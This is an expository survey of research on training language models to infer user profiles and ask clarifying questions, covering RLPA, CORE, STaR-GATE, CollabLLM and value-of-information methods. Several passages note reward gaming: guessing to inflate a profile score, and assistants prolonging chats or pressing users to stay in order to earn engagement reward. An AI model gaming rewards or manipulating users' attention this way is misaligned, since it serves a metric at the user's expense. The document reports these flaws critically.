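Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, used no stored replies. In their method, Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Alignment (RLPA), the model talks for up to ten turns with a simulated user played by GPT-4o-mini. Zhao and colleagues converted ALOE's personas into profiles with ten fields, including age, interests, occupation and marital status. At every turn, the model writes down what it has inferred about the user and then replies, and it receives a separate reward for each.

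The profile reward compares the model's inferred profile P̂ with the true profile P:

R_profile = 2 |P̂ ∩ P| / ( |P̂| + |P| )

This is the F1 score, which penalizes both omissions and mistakes. If Maureen's profile has 12 items and the model lists four, three of which are correct, the score is 6/16, or 0.375.

As a side effect of the formula, adding a guess raises the expected score whenever the guess's chance of being right exceeds half the current score (19% here). The model therefore does better by guessing Maureen's marital status than by leaving it blank. Some of the supposedly true answers were also guesses, because the conversion prompt required GPT-4o-mini to invent something plausible when a persona lacked information for a field. A model can therefore earn reward by learning which details GPT-4o-mini tends to invent.

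For the response reward, GPT-4o-mini plays someone on the social network Weibo who has just added a new contact, and decides whether to continue the chat. The reply gets 1 if it is natural, relevant to the user's interests, logical, engaging and informative, and 0 if it fails any of these criteria. Human annotators agreed with 87% of these decisions in a sample of 300.

Zhao and colleagues add the two rewards and train with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In PPO, a second network predicts how much reward will follow from each point in a conversation. Training makes replies more probable if they lead to more reward than predicted, and limits how much the model can change in one update. Because the prediction includes later turns, a question that gets Maureen to mention her years as a bus driver can get credit when the profile improves at the next turn, which is impossible with ALOE's loss.

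The test used 74 new personas, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply met all five criteria. The table shows the percentage of replies that did. SFT, DPO and RLPA all started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that scored 8% on average without extra training. GPT-4o had no extra training but was prompted to criticize and revise its own replies.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Average, all turns | Average, turns 3–10 |
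|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.7 | 24.3 | 59.5 | 55.4 | 44.3 | 52.0 |
| DPO | 6.8 | 14.9 | 70.3 | 52.7 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| RLPA | 62.2 | 68.9 | 73.0 | 79.7 | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.5 | 40.5 | 89.2 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 86.5 |

(Zhao and colleagues report an overall average of 45.3 for DPO, but their figures for the ten turns average 49.9.)

RLPA's biggest lead comes at turn 1, when the user has said only "Hello" and hasn't revealed any preferences, so RLPA must have learned an opening that the judge likes. That opening also explains why RLPA appears to match GPT-4o on average. The paper's abstract says that RLPA surpasses GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's average is slightly higher, and it leads by 11 points without the first two turns.

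The comparison with SFT and DPO is also uneven. RLPA trained against a simulated user and a judge that had the same instructions as those in the test, while SFT and DPO trained against neither. Zhao and colleagues gave SFT one pass through the data instead of ALOE's three, and set DPO's β to 0.01 instead of 0.9, so their baselines don't reproduce Wu and colleagues' recipe.

The later turns are stronger evidence for RLPA. DPO's score drops from 70 at turn 6 to 53 at turn 10, while RLPA's rises from 74 to 80. With 74 users, each score has a margin of error of around 10 points, but the 27-point gap at turn 10 is much larger. Covariate shift would produce this pattern, since only RLPA trained on conversations it had helped write. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues changed the user's preferences at turn 6. DPO's score fell from 72 to 26 at that turn, while RLPA scored 70 and reached 82 by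 turn 9.

Most of the improvement comes from the response reward. Training with that reward alone gave an average of 66.2, compared with 45.5 for the profile reward alone. Adding the profile reward to the response reward raised the average by about seven points. This gain is worthwhile, but scoring the profile introduces errors because a language model has to count how many items match. In tests of six models, o3-mini gave the exact count 77% of the time and GPT-4o-mini only 35%.

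### Newer ways to train

RLPA's model infers the profile anew at each turn, so a passing remark can displace something the user established long before. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, address this with a system called CORE. For each field of the profile, CORE keeps a probability b(v) for every possible value v. When a new message arrives, it decides whether to commit the new evidence to the profile, defer judgment or ignore it. If it commits, the update is

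b_new(v) ∝ b_old(v) · exp( g · Δ(v) )

where Δ(v) measures how strongly the message supports v, and g, between 0 and 1, determines how much the evidence counts. Suppose CORE is 80% sure that Maureen likes thorough explanations and 20% sure that she likes brief ones. She then writes "just quickly today", which favours brief by a difference of 2 in Δ. With g at 1, the probability of "thorough" drops to 35%. With g at 0.3 it drops to 69%, and if CORE ignores the remark it stays at 80%.

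CORE then decides whether to answer or ask for clarification. It learns all these decisions through SFT on labelled examples, followed by PPO. The PPO reward weights correct update decisions at 35%, profile accuracy at 30%, the reply at 25% and appropriate clarification at 10%. On ALOE with Llama-3.2-3B, SFT scored 36.2, DPO 64.3, RLPA 75.8 and CORE 82.9. Removing the clarification step reduced CORE's score to 80.1.

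In the same comparison, an untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.3, higher than the 3B model trained with RLPA. A developer should therefore check whether a larger model already performs well enough before building a training system. CORE also needs labels for the true profile and the correct update decisions. Simulated users can provide these labels, but records of real conversations don't normally include them.

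Developers can avoid running a simulated user by using reinforcement learning on recorded conversations. In *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to update a profile after each recorded message and rewarded it for matching the user's true preferences. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same input and judges each against the rest of the group, so it doesn't need PPO's second network. Their system scored 87.5% on ALOE, against 78.4% for DPO and 73.2% for SFT. But a recorded user gives the same next message whatever the model does, so the model can't learn from the effects of its own questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore used a separate round of fine-tuning to teach it when to ask questions, on conversations that lacked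 the information needed for an answer.

*TriAlign* (2026) also uses stored conversations, because the rewards for live training often require human annotation or a reward model. It cites earlier work that reduces the method to SFT with a weight on each conversation, so high-reward conversations and the questions in them count for more. This is probably the easiest way to improve an existing SFT system, but it gives every reply in a conversation the same weight.

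The most recent work uses more information from the simulated user. *MIMESIS* (2026) first trains a simulator, then freezes it and trains the assistant with it, using a multi-turn version of GRPO. Besides messages, the simulator produces private thoughts and reactions, which *MIMESIS* turns into coaching notes on individual replies. These notes guide the assistant's training, while the assistant writes its replies from the visible conversation alone. ALOE's extract works similarly, but its notes cover what the user has revealed so far, whereas a simulator's reactions can also reflect how the user received the assistant's reply.

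Users also differ in how generously they score. A 0.6 is a low score from someone who usually gives 0.8, but a high one from someone who usually gives 0.4. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges each new score against a running average and spread of that user's scores. It also normalizes the rewards for task quality and personal fit separately before combining them, so that differences between users' scales don't distort the measure of quality. Its agents receive the user's profile at the start, but the same correction could be useful when the model has to discover it.

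A model can also keep training while it talks to the user. *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (2025) does this with ROSA, a method that updates the model after each turn and resets it for the next user. On ALOE, Qwen3-8B averaged 4.40 out of 5 with ROSA and 3.78 without it. Most of the benefit came early. The scores were 4.33 and 3.21 at turn 4, and 4.99 and 4.70 by turn 10. But the feedback ROSA received on every reply was a score from the same judge that measured the result. In practice, a service would have to get similar feedback by asking users to rate each reply or by estimating their satisfaction from what they write.

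Rewarding a model for a user's reactions also gives it an incentive to manipulate those reactions. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) warns that assistants may prolong a conversation with repetitive questions or by pressing the user to stay, without improving its content. Its simulated user can leave, and the assistant's reward depends partly on the estimated probability that it will leave at each turn. This penalizes questions that bore the user, but like RLPA's test of whether the user would keep chatting, it still rewards the assistant for holding the user's attention. Maureen might be better served by a single useful answer about her tomatoes, even if she then closed the chat.

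## Training a model to ask questions that pay off later

When Maureen writes that her tomato leaves have turned yellow, an assistant can name the most likely cause or ask how often she waters. Suppose the guess would satisfy 40% of the gardeners who send this message, while an answer given after asking would satisfy 90%, which makes the question worth the extra turn. Someone who rates only the next reply will still usually prefer the guess, as the UltraFeedback ratings suggested.

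Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this way of collecting ratings is why chat models so often assume one meaning of an ambiguous request. Judge models can have the same bias. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, describe a user who wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave finished code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other first asked what the user needed. A judge model scoring the replies for helpfulness preferred the code, although it was wrong.

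The problem arises with PPO as well as DPO. Shaikh and colleagues found that PPO reduced a model's follow-up questions, clarifications and acknowledgments by 7.0% on average, and reduced its agreement with people about where to use them by 39%.

Several training methods now reward a model's question based on what follows it. Two of them, *STaR-GATE* and Zhang, Knox and Choi's method, date from 2024 and used models that are long out of date. Their results are useful evidence about training methods but don't show how today's assistants behave.

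### Scoring a conversation by an ideal reply

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues built *STaR-GATE* on the idea that a good question makes the ideal reply easier to predict. The name combines GATE, by Li, Tamkin and colleagues, with STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which retrains a model on the reasoning that led it to correct answers.

The model in training, called the questioner, is Mistral 7B. It talks to a simulated user played by Mixtral 8x7B. A third model, the oracle, is GPT-4. It sees the user's persona and request but no conversation, and writes the ideal reply. Each round of training goes as follows:

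1. For every pair of a task and a persona, the questioner and the simulated user hold ten conversations, each with one to three questions.
2. Each conversation gets a score, which is the log-probability that the original, untrained questioner assigns to the oracle's reply after reading it.
3. The conversation with the highest score stays in the data, and the other nine drop out.
4. The current questioner writes a final reply to each remaining conversation.
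5. A fresh copy of the original questioner trains on the questions and the final replies. The user's answers remain in the context, but the model doesn't learn to imitate them.

The new questioner then starts the next round, for three rounds in all. In symbols, the score in step 2 is

score(s) = log π₀(g | t, s)

where t is the task, s the conversation, g the oracle's reply and π₀ the original questioner. Suppose g is 200 tokens long, and Maureen's answer about watering makes each token 5% more probable than her answer about the accordion would. The first conversation then scores higher by 200 × log 1.05, or about 9.8. All ten conversations compete over the same g, so quirks of GPT-4's prose that make every reply harder to predict have little effect on which one wins. And because π₀ never changes, the questioner can't raise its score by getting better at imitating the oracle. It has to get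 more useful answers out of the user.

Step 4 is a regularizer, an addition that keeps training from spoiling something the model could already do. A questioner that trains only on questions may forget how to answer. Andukuri and colleagues therefore penalize the change in its final replies from one round to the next:

KL( πₙ₋₁(r | t, s) ‖ πₙ(r | t, s) )

Here r is a final reply, πₙ is the questioner after round n, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. In practice, the training method approximates the KL penalty by adding the previous questioner's own reply to the training text.

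The data consist of 550 everyday requests, such as which wine goes with steak, and 110 personas written by GPT-4. Each of the two training sets has 250 tasks and 50 personas, and the test set has 50 tasks and 10 personas, which makes 25,500 pairs of task and persona in total. Rounds alternate between the training sets, so the questioner never generates conversations about tasks it has just trained on. Each round takes 125,000 simulated conversations.

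In the test, the trained questioner and the original model each held their own conversation and then wrote a final reply. GPT-4 read the persona and chose between the two replies. After two rounds, GPT-4 chose the trained questioner's reply in 72% of about 300 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

Leaving out the regularizer made the win rate fall from round to round. One test persona, Zara, is an astrophysicist who wants to prepare for a job interview. When it was time to advise her, the model trained without the regularizer instead asked how she planned to highlight her research.

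Training on the oracle's replies instead of the questioner's own also failed. The win rate dropped, then settled at 50%. This model advised Zara to rehearse with her pet python, Nimbus, though her persona doesn't mention a python. The oracle sees the whole persona, so imitating its replies can teach a model to state details the user hasn't shared, which ALOE's extractor is meant to prevent. The failed variant had slightly higher log-probabilities than the full method, so higher log-probabilities don't guarantee better replies.

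Andukuri and colleagues also tested whether the questions drew out anything specific to the user. In this control, the simulated user answered with a different persona's details, but the score was still the log-probability of the ideal reply for the original persona. The log-probability rose over the rounds, though it stayed much lower than with the right persona. They attribute the rise to overlap between personas, since a bistro owner and a retired detective may both like cooking and music. Any talk about the task may also make a reply to it more predictable. Under either explanation, only the gap between the two conditions reflects knowledge of the individual. The control measured log-probabilities and not win rates, so it doesn't show how much of the 72% win rate depends on knowing the user.

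A further test suggests that better questions explain only part of the improvement. When the original model wrote the final replies from the trained questioner's conversations, it won 57% of comparisons after two rounds and 50% after three. Roughly two thirds of the improvement therefore depended on training the model to use what the user had told it. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) reports a similar split in question answering. SFT quickly taught the model when to ask, but its final answers remained much less accurate than its decisions about asking, even when it had rightly chosen to ask.

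The method doesn't seem to need a particularly strong oracle. With Llama 3 8B as both questioner and simulated user, one round gave a win rate of 66% with GPT-4 as the oracle and 65% with Llama 3 8B as the oracle. The choice of simulated user mattered more. The Mistral questioner's best win rate fell to 65% when Mistral 7B simulated the user in the test, and to 62% when Gemma 7B did.

*STaR-GATE* doesn't teach a model when to ask. It prompts the questioner to ask a question at every turn and sets the length of each conversation at random. It also doesn't use the nine losing conversations, which contain examples of poor questions. *TO-GATE* (2025) addresses this with contrastive training, which penalizes ineffective questions, and reports better results on the same kind of task.

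### Scoring a question by the answer that follows it

Zhang, Knox and Choi let the conversation run for one more exchange before anyone rates it, and call the resulting labels double-turn preferences. Their example is the query "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, neither GPT-4 nor Gemini asked which sport the user meant. GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, while Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback.

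Suppose five people send this query, and three of them mean soccer. A direct answer about soccer satisfies three of the five. If the model asks "Soccer or American football?", each user replies, the model answers each one separately, and all five can get what they wanted. The score of a question q is the share of users who end up with the right answer:

score(q) = (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ match(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

Here k is the number of users, yᵢ is the answer that user i expected, and ŷᵢ is the answer the model gives after user i's reply. The function match is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise.

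Asking which season the user has in mind doesn't establish the sport, so it might still satisfy only the three soccer fans, the same number as the direct answer. A tie goes to the direct answer, because a question that helps nobody wastes a turn. Asking about the sport also gains nothing if the model has no information about American football salaries, so the direct answer is preferred then too. The labels therefore teach the model to ask when it can use the reply, which may not be every time a query is ambiguous.

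Zhang, Knox and Choi took Google search queries that several annotators had answered from Wikipedia, and treated each distinct answer as a user with a different intention. They first used SFT to train the model on 8,800 example questions written by GPT-4. The trained model then proposed six questions for each of about 65,000 further queries, and they used DPO to train it on pairs of these questions ranked by the score above. A small fine-tuned model simulated the users in training and GPT-4 simulated them in the test, so that the assistant couldn't succeed just by adapting to one simulator.

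The test had 1,960 queries, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The table gives F1, which here compares the answers the users received with the answers they expected.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, SFT only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, DPO on single-turn ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, DPO on likelihood of the expected answers | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
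| Always ask, DPO on double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Ask or answer, DPO on double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Models trained on double-turn preferences scored 4.4 to 5.0 points higher than the better of those trained with SFT or single-turn ratings. They also outscored models trained with the likelihood score, which resembles the one in *STaR-GATE*, though by only 0.6 points with Llama 3.

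Part of the advantage over single-turn ratings may come from the source of the labels rather than from looking ahead. The single-turn ratings came from Starling, a general-purpose reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, while the double-turn labels relied on expected answers for this kind of query. A fairer comparison would have given the single-turn rater the expected answers too.

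Asking also raised scores on queries with only one meaning, from 25.4 to 38.3 with Llama 2, but the simulated user may have given away part of the answer. It had access to the expected answer, and although Zhang, Knox and Choi rejected replies that contained all of it, a reply could still include a hint. In one example, the user wants the release date of a Percy Jackson film. The model asked whether the user meant the film from 2013 or the one from 2022, and the simulated user picked 2013. The model then gave the correct day in August 2013, while the model that answered directly gave 2010. A real person looking up the date might not have known the year.

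The models that could choose between asking and answering asked about 56 to 61% of the time. The researchers tested these choices by measuring how accurately each model recognized queries that had one meaning and that it could answer correctly without help. Double-turn training beat the best alternative by 1.8 points with Llama 2, 3.6 with Llama 3 and 4.1 with Gemma, an average of about 3, which matches the 3% in the paper's abstract. The models' ability to choose is still modest. Llama 2 was 61.9% accurate, compared with 55.4% for asking at random with the same frequency. Its choices agreed with human judgments of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% for random choice.

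The published figures for always asking also come from using separate models for asking and answering. Merging the two into one model lowered F1 by 1.9 to 4.1 points.

For personal preferences, the main obstacle is the match function. The football query has a correct answer for each meaning, but there's no correct length for an explanation of tomato diseases. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out that no ground truth exists for checking whether a clarification about subjective attributes succeeded. A developer could have each simulated user rate the final reply instead, but the labels would be only as reliable as those ratings.

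Recent work combines the likelihood score with explicit training in when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question by

log π_ref(g | with the user's reply) − log π_ref(g | without it)

where g is the correct answer and π_ref a frozen model. The subtraction gives each question credit only for what its own answer added. A second reward at the end of the conversation depends on whether the query really was ambiguous. Their 7B model beat the strongest outside competitor on three question-answering benchmarks, although that competitor was larger. This method, too, needs a known answer.

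### Scoring a reply by sampled continuations

CollabLLM extends the look-ahead to any kind of reply and to tasks that take many turns. Its multiturn-aware reward is the average value of the conversations that could follow a reply:

MR(m | h, g) = E[ R(h, m, f | g) ]

Here m is the reply, h the conversation before it, g the user's goal, and f a possible continuation. The value of a conversation has three parts:

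R = S − min(λ · tokens, 1) + J

S measures success at the task, for instance how closely the finished document resembles the one the user wanted. The middle term is a penalty that grows with the amount the user reads and writes, up to a limit of 1. J is a judge model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, from 0 to 1.

Averaging over every possible continuation is impossible, so Wu, Galley and colleagues sample three, each with at most two further turns. They have GPT-4o-mini play the user, giving it the goal and instructing it to be vague at first. These short simulations take less compute than REFUEL's approach of playing every conversation to its end.

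Suppose Maureen wants help with a letter asking the allotment committee for a tap near her plot. She wants a friendly letter with a joke about her knee, but hasn't said so. Reply A is a complete formal letter. Reply B asks what tone she wants and why she needs the tap. With λ at 0.0001, the value used for documents, three continuations of each reply might score as follows.

| Reply | Continuation | S | Tokens | J | R |
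|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | She asks for a warmer tone | 0.4 | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A | She mentions her knee and gets a new draft | 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| A | She complains that it sounds like a solicitor | 0.3 | 2,500 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| B | "Friendly, my knee's had it" | 0.6 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.30 |
| B | She explains at length, with the joke | 0.7 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| B | "Oh, whatever you think best" | 0.3 | 1,500 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

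Reply A averages 0.60 and reply B averages 1.15, so B becomes the preferred reply. If the replies had been scored immediately on how closely they resembled the letter she wants, A might have received 0.4 and B zero, since B contains no letter. The last row shows why one continuation isn't enough, because a good question sometimes gets a useless answer, and a single unlucky sample could have made the two replies look almost equal.

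The example also shows a weakness in the reward. B leads by 0.55, but only 0.13 of that comes from a better letter and 0.08 from less text, while 0.33 comes from J. Under the judge's instructions, only assistants that ask all the relevant questions get the top rating, so a model can earn reward for asking even if the answers don't help. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) found this kind of rating too coarse in film recommendation. Two replies to the same query got interactivity scores of 0.9 and 0.8, but one reduced entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty, by 1.73 and the other by 0.73.

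Wu, Galley and colleagues made training data by having GPT-4o play the assistant and write several replies at each turn. The replies with the highest and lowest multiturn-aware rewards became the preferred and rejected replies. The conversation then continued from the preferred reply, whereas ALOE picks between its two at random. They produced 500 conversations for each of three tasks and used them to train Llama-3.1-8B with SFT or DPO. In a further stage, the model being trained played the assistant in the simulation, so that it could learn from the results of its own replies. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) classes CollabLLM as training on fixed logs, but that is true only of the versions without this further stage.

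In the simulated tests, the user wanted a document like an existing article, working code, or the solution to a hard math problem. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share.

| | Documents (BLEU) | Code (% passing tests) | Maths (% correct) | Interactivity, average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 37 |
| Untrained, prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 47 |
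| DPO on stored conversations | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 60 |
| DPO with further live training | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 68 |

The paper's abstract reports 18.5% higher task performance than the best baseline. This figure is an average of relative gains. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. On the 200 maths problems, the model solved 33 (16.5%) and the baseline solved 25 (12.5%), a difference that could be due to chance. The gain in interactivity is much larger, but the model was trained on that sort of rating.

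A comparison of rewards on the document task provides better evidence for looking ahead. Versions trained to maximize the immediate reply's helpfulness, its task score, or its task score combined with efficiency and interactivity all did worse than versions that sampled future turns. In the Python function example, the question scored slightly higher than the faulty code when efficiency and interactivity were added to the immediate score, and looking two or three turns ahead made the difference much larger.

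Training on coding also led the model to ask more clarifying questions on a new kind of task, though some were unnecessary. Wu, Galley and colleagues gave the coding-trained version questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model and 15% for GPT-4o. It also did so on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10% and 4%.

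Unlike the other methods here, CollabLLM was also tested with real users. Wu, Galley and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs, to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight exchanges with an assistant. Each person was given one of three assistants without being told which: the untrained Llama, the same model with a prompt to ask questions, or CollabLLM.

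Among people who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model. The abstract's claim that user satisfaction rose by 17.6% appears to come from this difference of 17.6 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 60 people, so the margin of error is about as large as the difference. The evidence for higher engagement is a little stronger, as 63.8% found CollabLLM highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the untrained model. People using CollabLLM also took 10.4% less time than those using the untrained model and 15.6% less than those using the prompted one.

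Participants' comments help explain the times. One said the untrained assistant "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another said the prompted one kept repeating its questions. Some participants praised CollabLLM for raising things they hadn't thought of, but one complained of having to repeat information to it too.

The study's design probably favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants first made notes about what they wanted to write and were instructed to share them gradually, so they had answers ready that the assistant hadn't yet seen. Someone who puts everything into the first message would have less use for the questions.

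### Taking answers away and learning to ask for them

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to ask questions without rating them. The method starts with a complete user profile, removes information piece by piece, and trains the model to ask questions that recover what was removed.

They took the idea from diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures by removing noise that the developers have added. Here the noise consists of missing answers. In the forward process, Gemini 2.0 converts a user's profile into labelled fields, orders the fields from general to specific, and writes questions Q₀, Q₁, …, Qₙ₋₁ in that order, each with its answer from the profile. The answers then disappear in reverse, starting with the most specific. If P is the full profile, the partial profile before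 question Qₜ is

Pₜ = P without the answers to Qₜ, Qₜ₊₁, …, Qₙ₋₁

One film fan in the data likes action, adventure, fantasy and comedy, silly humour, and the directors Steven Spielberg, Michael Bay and Ron Howard, but has little interest in animated musicals. The method deletes the remark about musicals first, then the directors, then the humour, and finally the genres, which leaves an empty profile. Each deletion produces a training example whose input is the remaining profile and whose output is the question that would recover the deleted answer.

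In the reverse process, a second model, Gemma 7B, learns to produce these questions through ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It learns to ask about genres when the profile is empty. Once it has the answer, its input resembles a later training example, so it asks a narrower question.

Montazeralghaem and colleagues tested the questioner on profiles that a language model had written from people's film ratings in MovieLens, a standard dataset for recommendation research. The questioner started with no information about a simulated user and could ask up to ten questions. The researchers then compared the profile it built with the true one. Training raised ROUGE, another measure of shared wording, from 0.40 to 0.68, and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions followed the intended order, with genre and decade early, directors and tone later, and humour and special effects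 towards the end.

The model also needed a record of its own questions, because it repeated itself more when the partial profile contained only the answers. Adding the questions reduced the repetition and improved the trained model's results. The same change made the untrained model's results worse, because the new questions it asked instead were poor.

These scores show that the model learned to fill in a profile, but not that it learned which parts of the profile matter. The trained questioner had seen many profiles with the same kinds of fields, so it could score well by asking about each of the usual fields. The simulated user, another Gemma model fine-tuned on the same generated questions, also helped by finding answers in the profile that an untrained Gemini model missed. The test didn't include film recommendations, so we can't tell whether the extra information would have improved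 them.

The lack of a task is a bigger problem outside recommendation. A film service can use almost anything it learns about someone's taste in films. But Maureen wants to save her tomatoes, and an assistant trained this way on ALOE's profiles might ask about her family and hobbies before asking how she waters the plants.

### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what developers must know about a user before training begins.

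| | Information about the user | Simulation for training | When the model learns to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STaR-GATE* | A persona, and an oracle's reply to each task | Ten conversations per task and persona in each round | Always, because the prompt demands it |
| Zhang, Knox and Choi | Several annotated answers to each query | One exchange per question and user | When more users will get the right answer |
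| CollabLLM | A goal, and a way to score the result | Three continuations of every candidate reply | When the later gain outweighs the extra text |
| Montazeralghaem and colleagues | A full profile | None for the questioner | Until the profile is complete or the limit of ten runs out |

Removing answers from profiles takes the least computation, because a single pass through each profile supplies all the training examples. CollabLLM takes the most computation per reply. Three continuations of two turns each require up to 12 new messages, so comparing two candidate replies takes up to 24, plus the judge's ratings. But CollabLLM can compare a question with an answer, a draft or a suggestion, and it penalizes the assistant for wasting the user's time.

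*STaR-GATE* would be the easiest to add to a project like ALOE, which already has personas. GPT-4o could write an ideal reply for each persona and task, and the published ablations show which shortcuts to avoid. CollabLLM's reward suits personalization better in principle, because a question has to improve the later conversation, not just make one particular reply more predictable. But friendly chat has no target document, so a judge with access to the persona would have to supply S, and J would need a smaller weight to keep the model from asking unnecessary questions. Double-turn preferences fit best where a user's choice has a checkable result, such as which of two cities called Portland a traveller means.

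The quality of the simulated user may matter as much as the choice of method. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same assistant with different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. After training with a language model prompted to play a user, the assistant won 50.6% of comparisons with its original version, which is no improvement. After training with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, it won 58.1%. The reward was a judge's score for the whole conversation, so the result doesn't contradict CollabLLM's user study, where training with a prompted simulator seems to have helped. It suggests that developers who have records of real conversations should use them to improve the simulated user before spending more compute on longer look-ahead.

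## Deciding what to ask and when to stop

*STaR-GATE*, double-turn preferences and CollabLLM all find good questions by trial. A simulated user answers, and a later score shows whether asking helped. Decision theory has an older way to put a number on a question before anyone asks it. The *value of information* is how much better the best available reply will be, on average, once the user has answered. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it as

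V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[ U(y) | h, a, o ] ] − max_y E[ U(y) | h ]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is a possible question, o is the user's answer, y is a reply, and U(y) measures how well the reply serves this user. The last term is the expected quality of the best reply the assistant could give now. The first term is the same quantity after the user has answered, averaged over the answers the user might give.

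### What a question is worth

Suppose gardeners who ask about yellow tomato leaves come in three types. The assistant has the frequency of each type, but not the type of the gardener it is talking to. It can give one of three replies, and the table shows how well each reply would suit each type, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Wants a quick fix (50%) | Wants a full explanation (30%) | Wants a quick fix without bottled fertilizer (20%) | Average |
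|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tip: bottled fertilizer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| Short tip: compost | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Full explanation | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

Without asking, the assistant should recommend compost, for an expected score of 0.62.

It could first ask, "Quick tip or full explanation?" The 30% who want an explanation get one, which scores 0.9. For the other 70%, compost is still the best choice and scores 0.76 on average. The expected score is 0.80, so the question is worth 0.18. Or it could ask, "Do you avoid bottled fertilizer?" The 20% who say yes get compost, which scores 0.9. The other 80% get the bottled fertilizer, which scores 0.71 on average. The expected score is 0.75, so this question is worth 0.13.

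In this formula no question has a negative value, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and send the reply it had planned. It has a reason to stop only if each question carries a penalty. If the penalty is 0.05, the assistant should ask about length first. If the gardener wants the full explanation, as Maureen does, that answer settles which reply to send, and a second question would be worth nothing. If the gardener wants a quick tip, asking about fertilizer would raise the expected score from 0.76 to 0.90, a gain of 0.14, so the assistant should ask that too. With a penalty of 0.15 it should stop after the first question, and with a penalty of 0.20 it should answer straight away. By the same calculation, an assistant should start asking again when a preference it thought it knew becomes doubtful.

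A question can remove a lot of uncertainty without helping the assistant choose a reply. If half of all gardeners own a cat, asking about cats yields one bit of information, more than the 0.72 bits from the fertilizer question, but no reply in the table depends on whether the user owns one. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and the wood probably matters more if the picture is for a furniture advertisement.

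An assistant can also stop too soon if it calculates the value of each question separately. The answer to "Do you have a soil-testing kit?" changes none of the replies, so the formula values the question at zero, even though a yes would let the assistant ask what the kit shows. To account for this, the assistant has to look several questions ahead, and the number of possible conversations grows quickly with each one.

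Real assistants don't have the percentages or scores in the table, and someone has to decide how much reply quality a minute of the user's time is worth. So researchers have looked for quantities that a training system can measure instead.

### Paying for a better guess about the user

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus at each turn to the usual reward at the end of the conversation. A user model estimates the probability of each user type from the conversation, and the assistant earns the bonus when that estimate improves. If Maureen's answer to a question raises the estimated probability of her true type from 0.3 to 0.9, the assistant earns about 0.6 at that turn.

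A bonus like this could teach an assistant to ask questions for their own sake. Potential-based shaping, a reinforcement-learning technique from 1999, is meant to prevent that. It requires the bonus at turn t to have the form

Fₜ = γ Φ(bₜ₊₁) − Φ(bₜ)

where bₜ is the user model's estimate before the turn and bₜ₊₁ the estimate after it. The potential Φ gives each estimate a score, for example the probability that it assigns to the user's true type, which the training system knows. The discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over a conversation of K turns, the intermediate terms cancel:

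Σₜ₌₁ᴷ γᵗ⁻¹ Fₜ = γᴷ Φ(bₖ₊₁) − Φ(b₁)

If the designer also sets the potential of a finished conversation to zero, the total bonus is −Φ(b₁), which is fixed before the assistant writes anything. Every way of conducting the conversation then receives the same bonus, so the one with the highest original reward is still the best.

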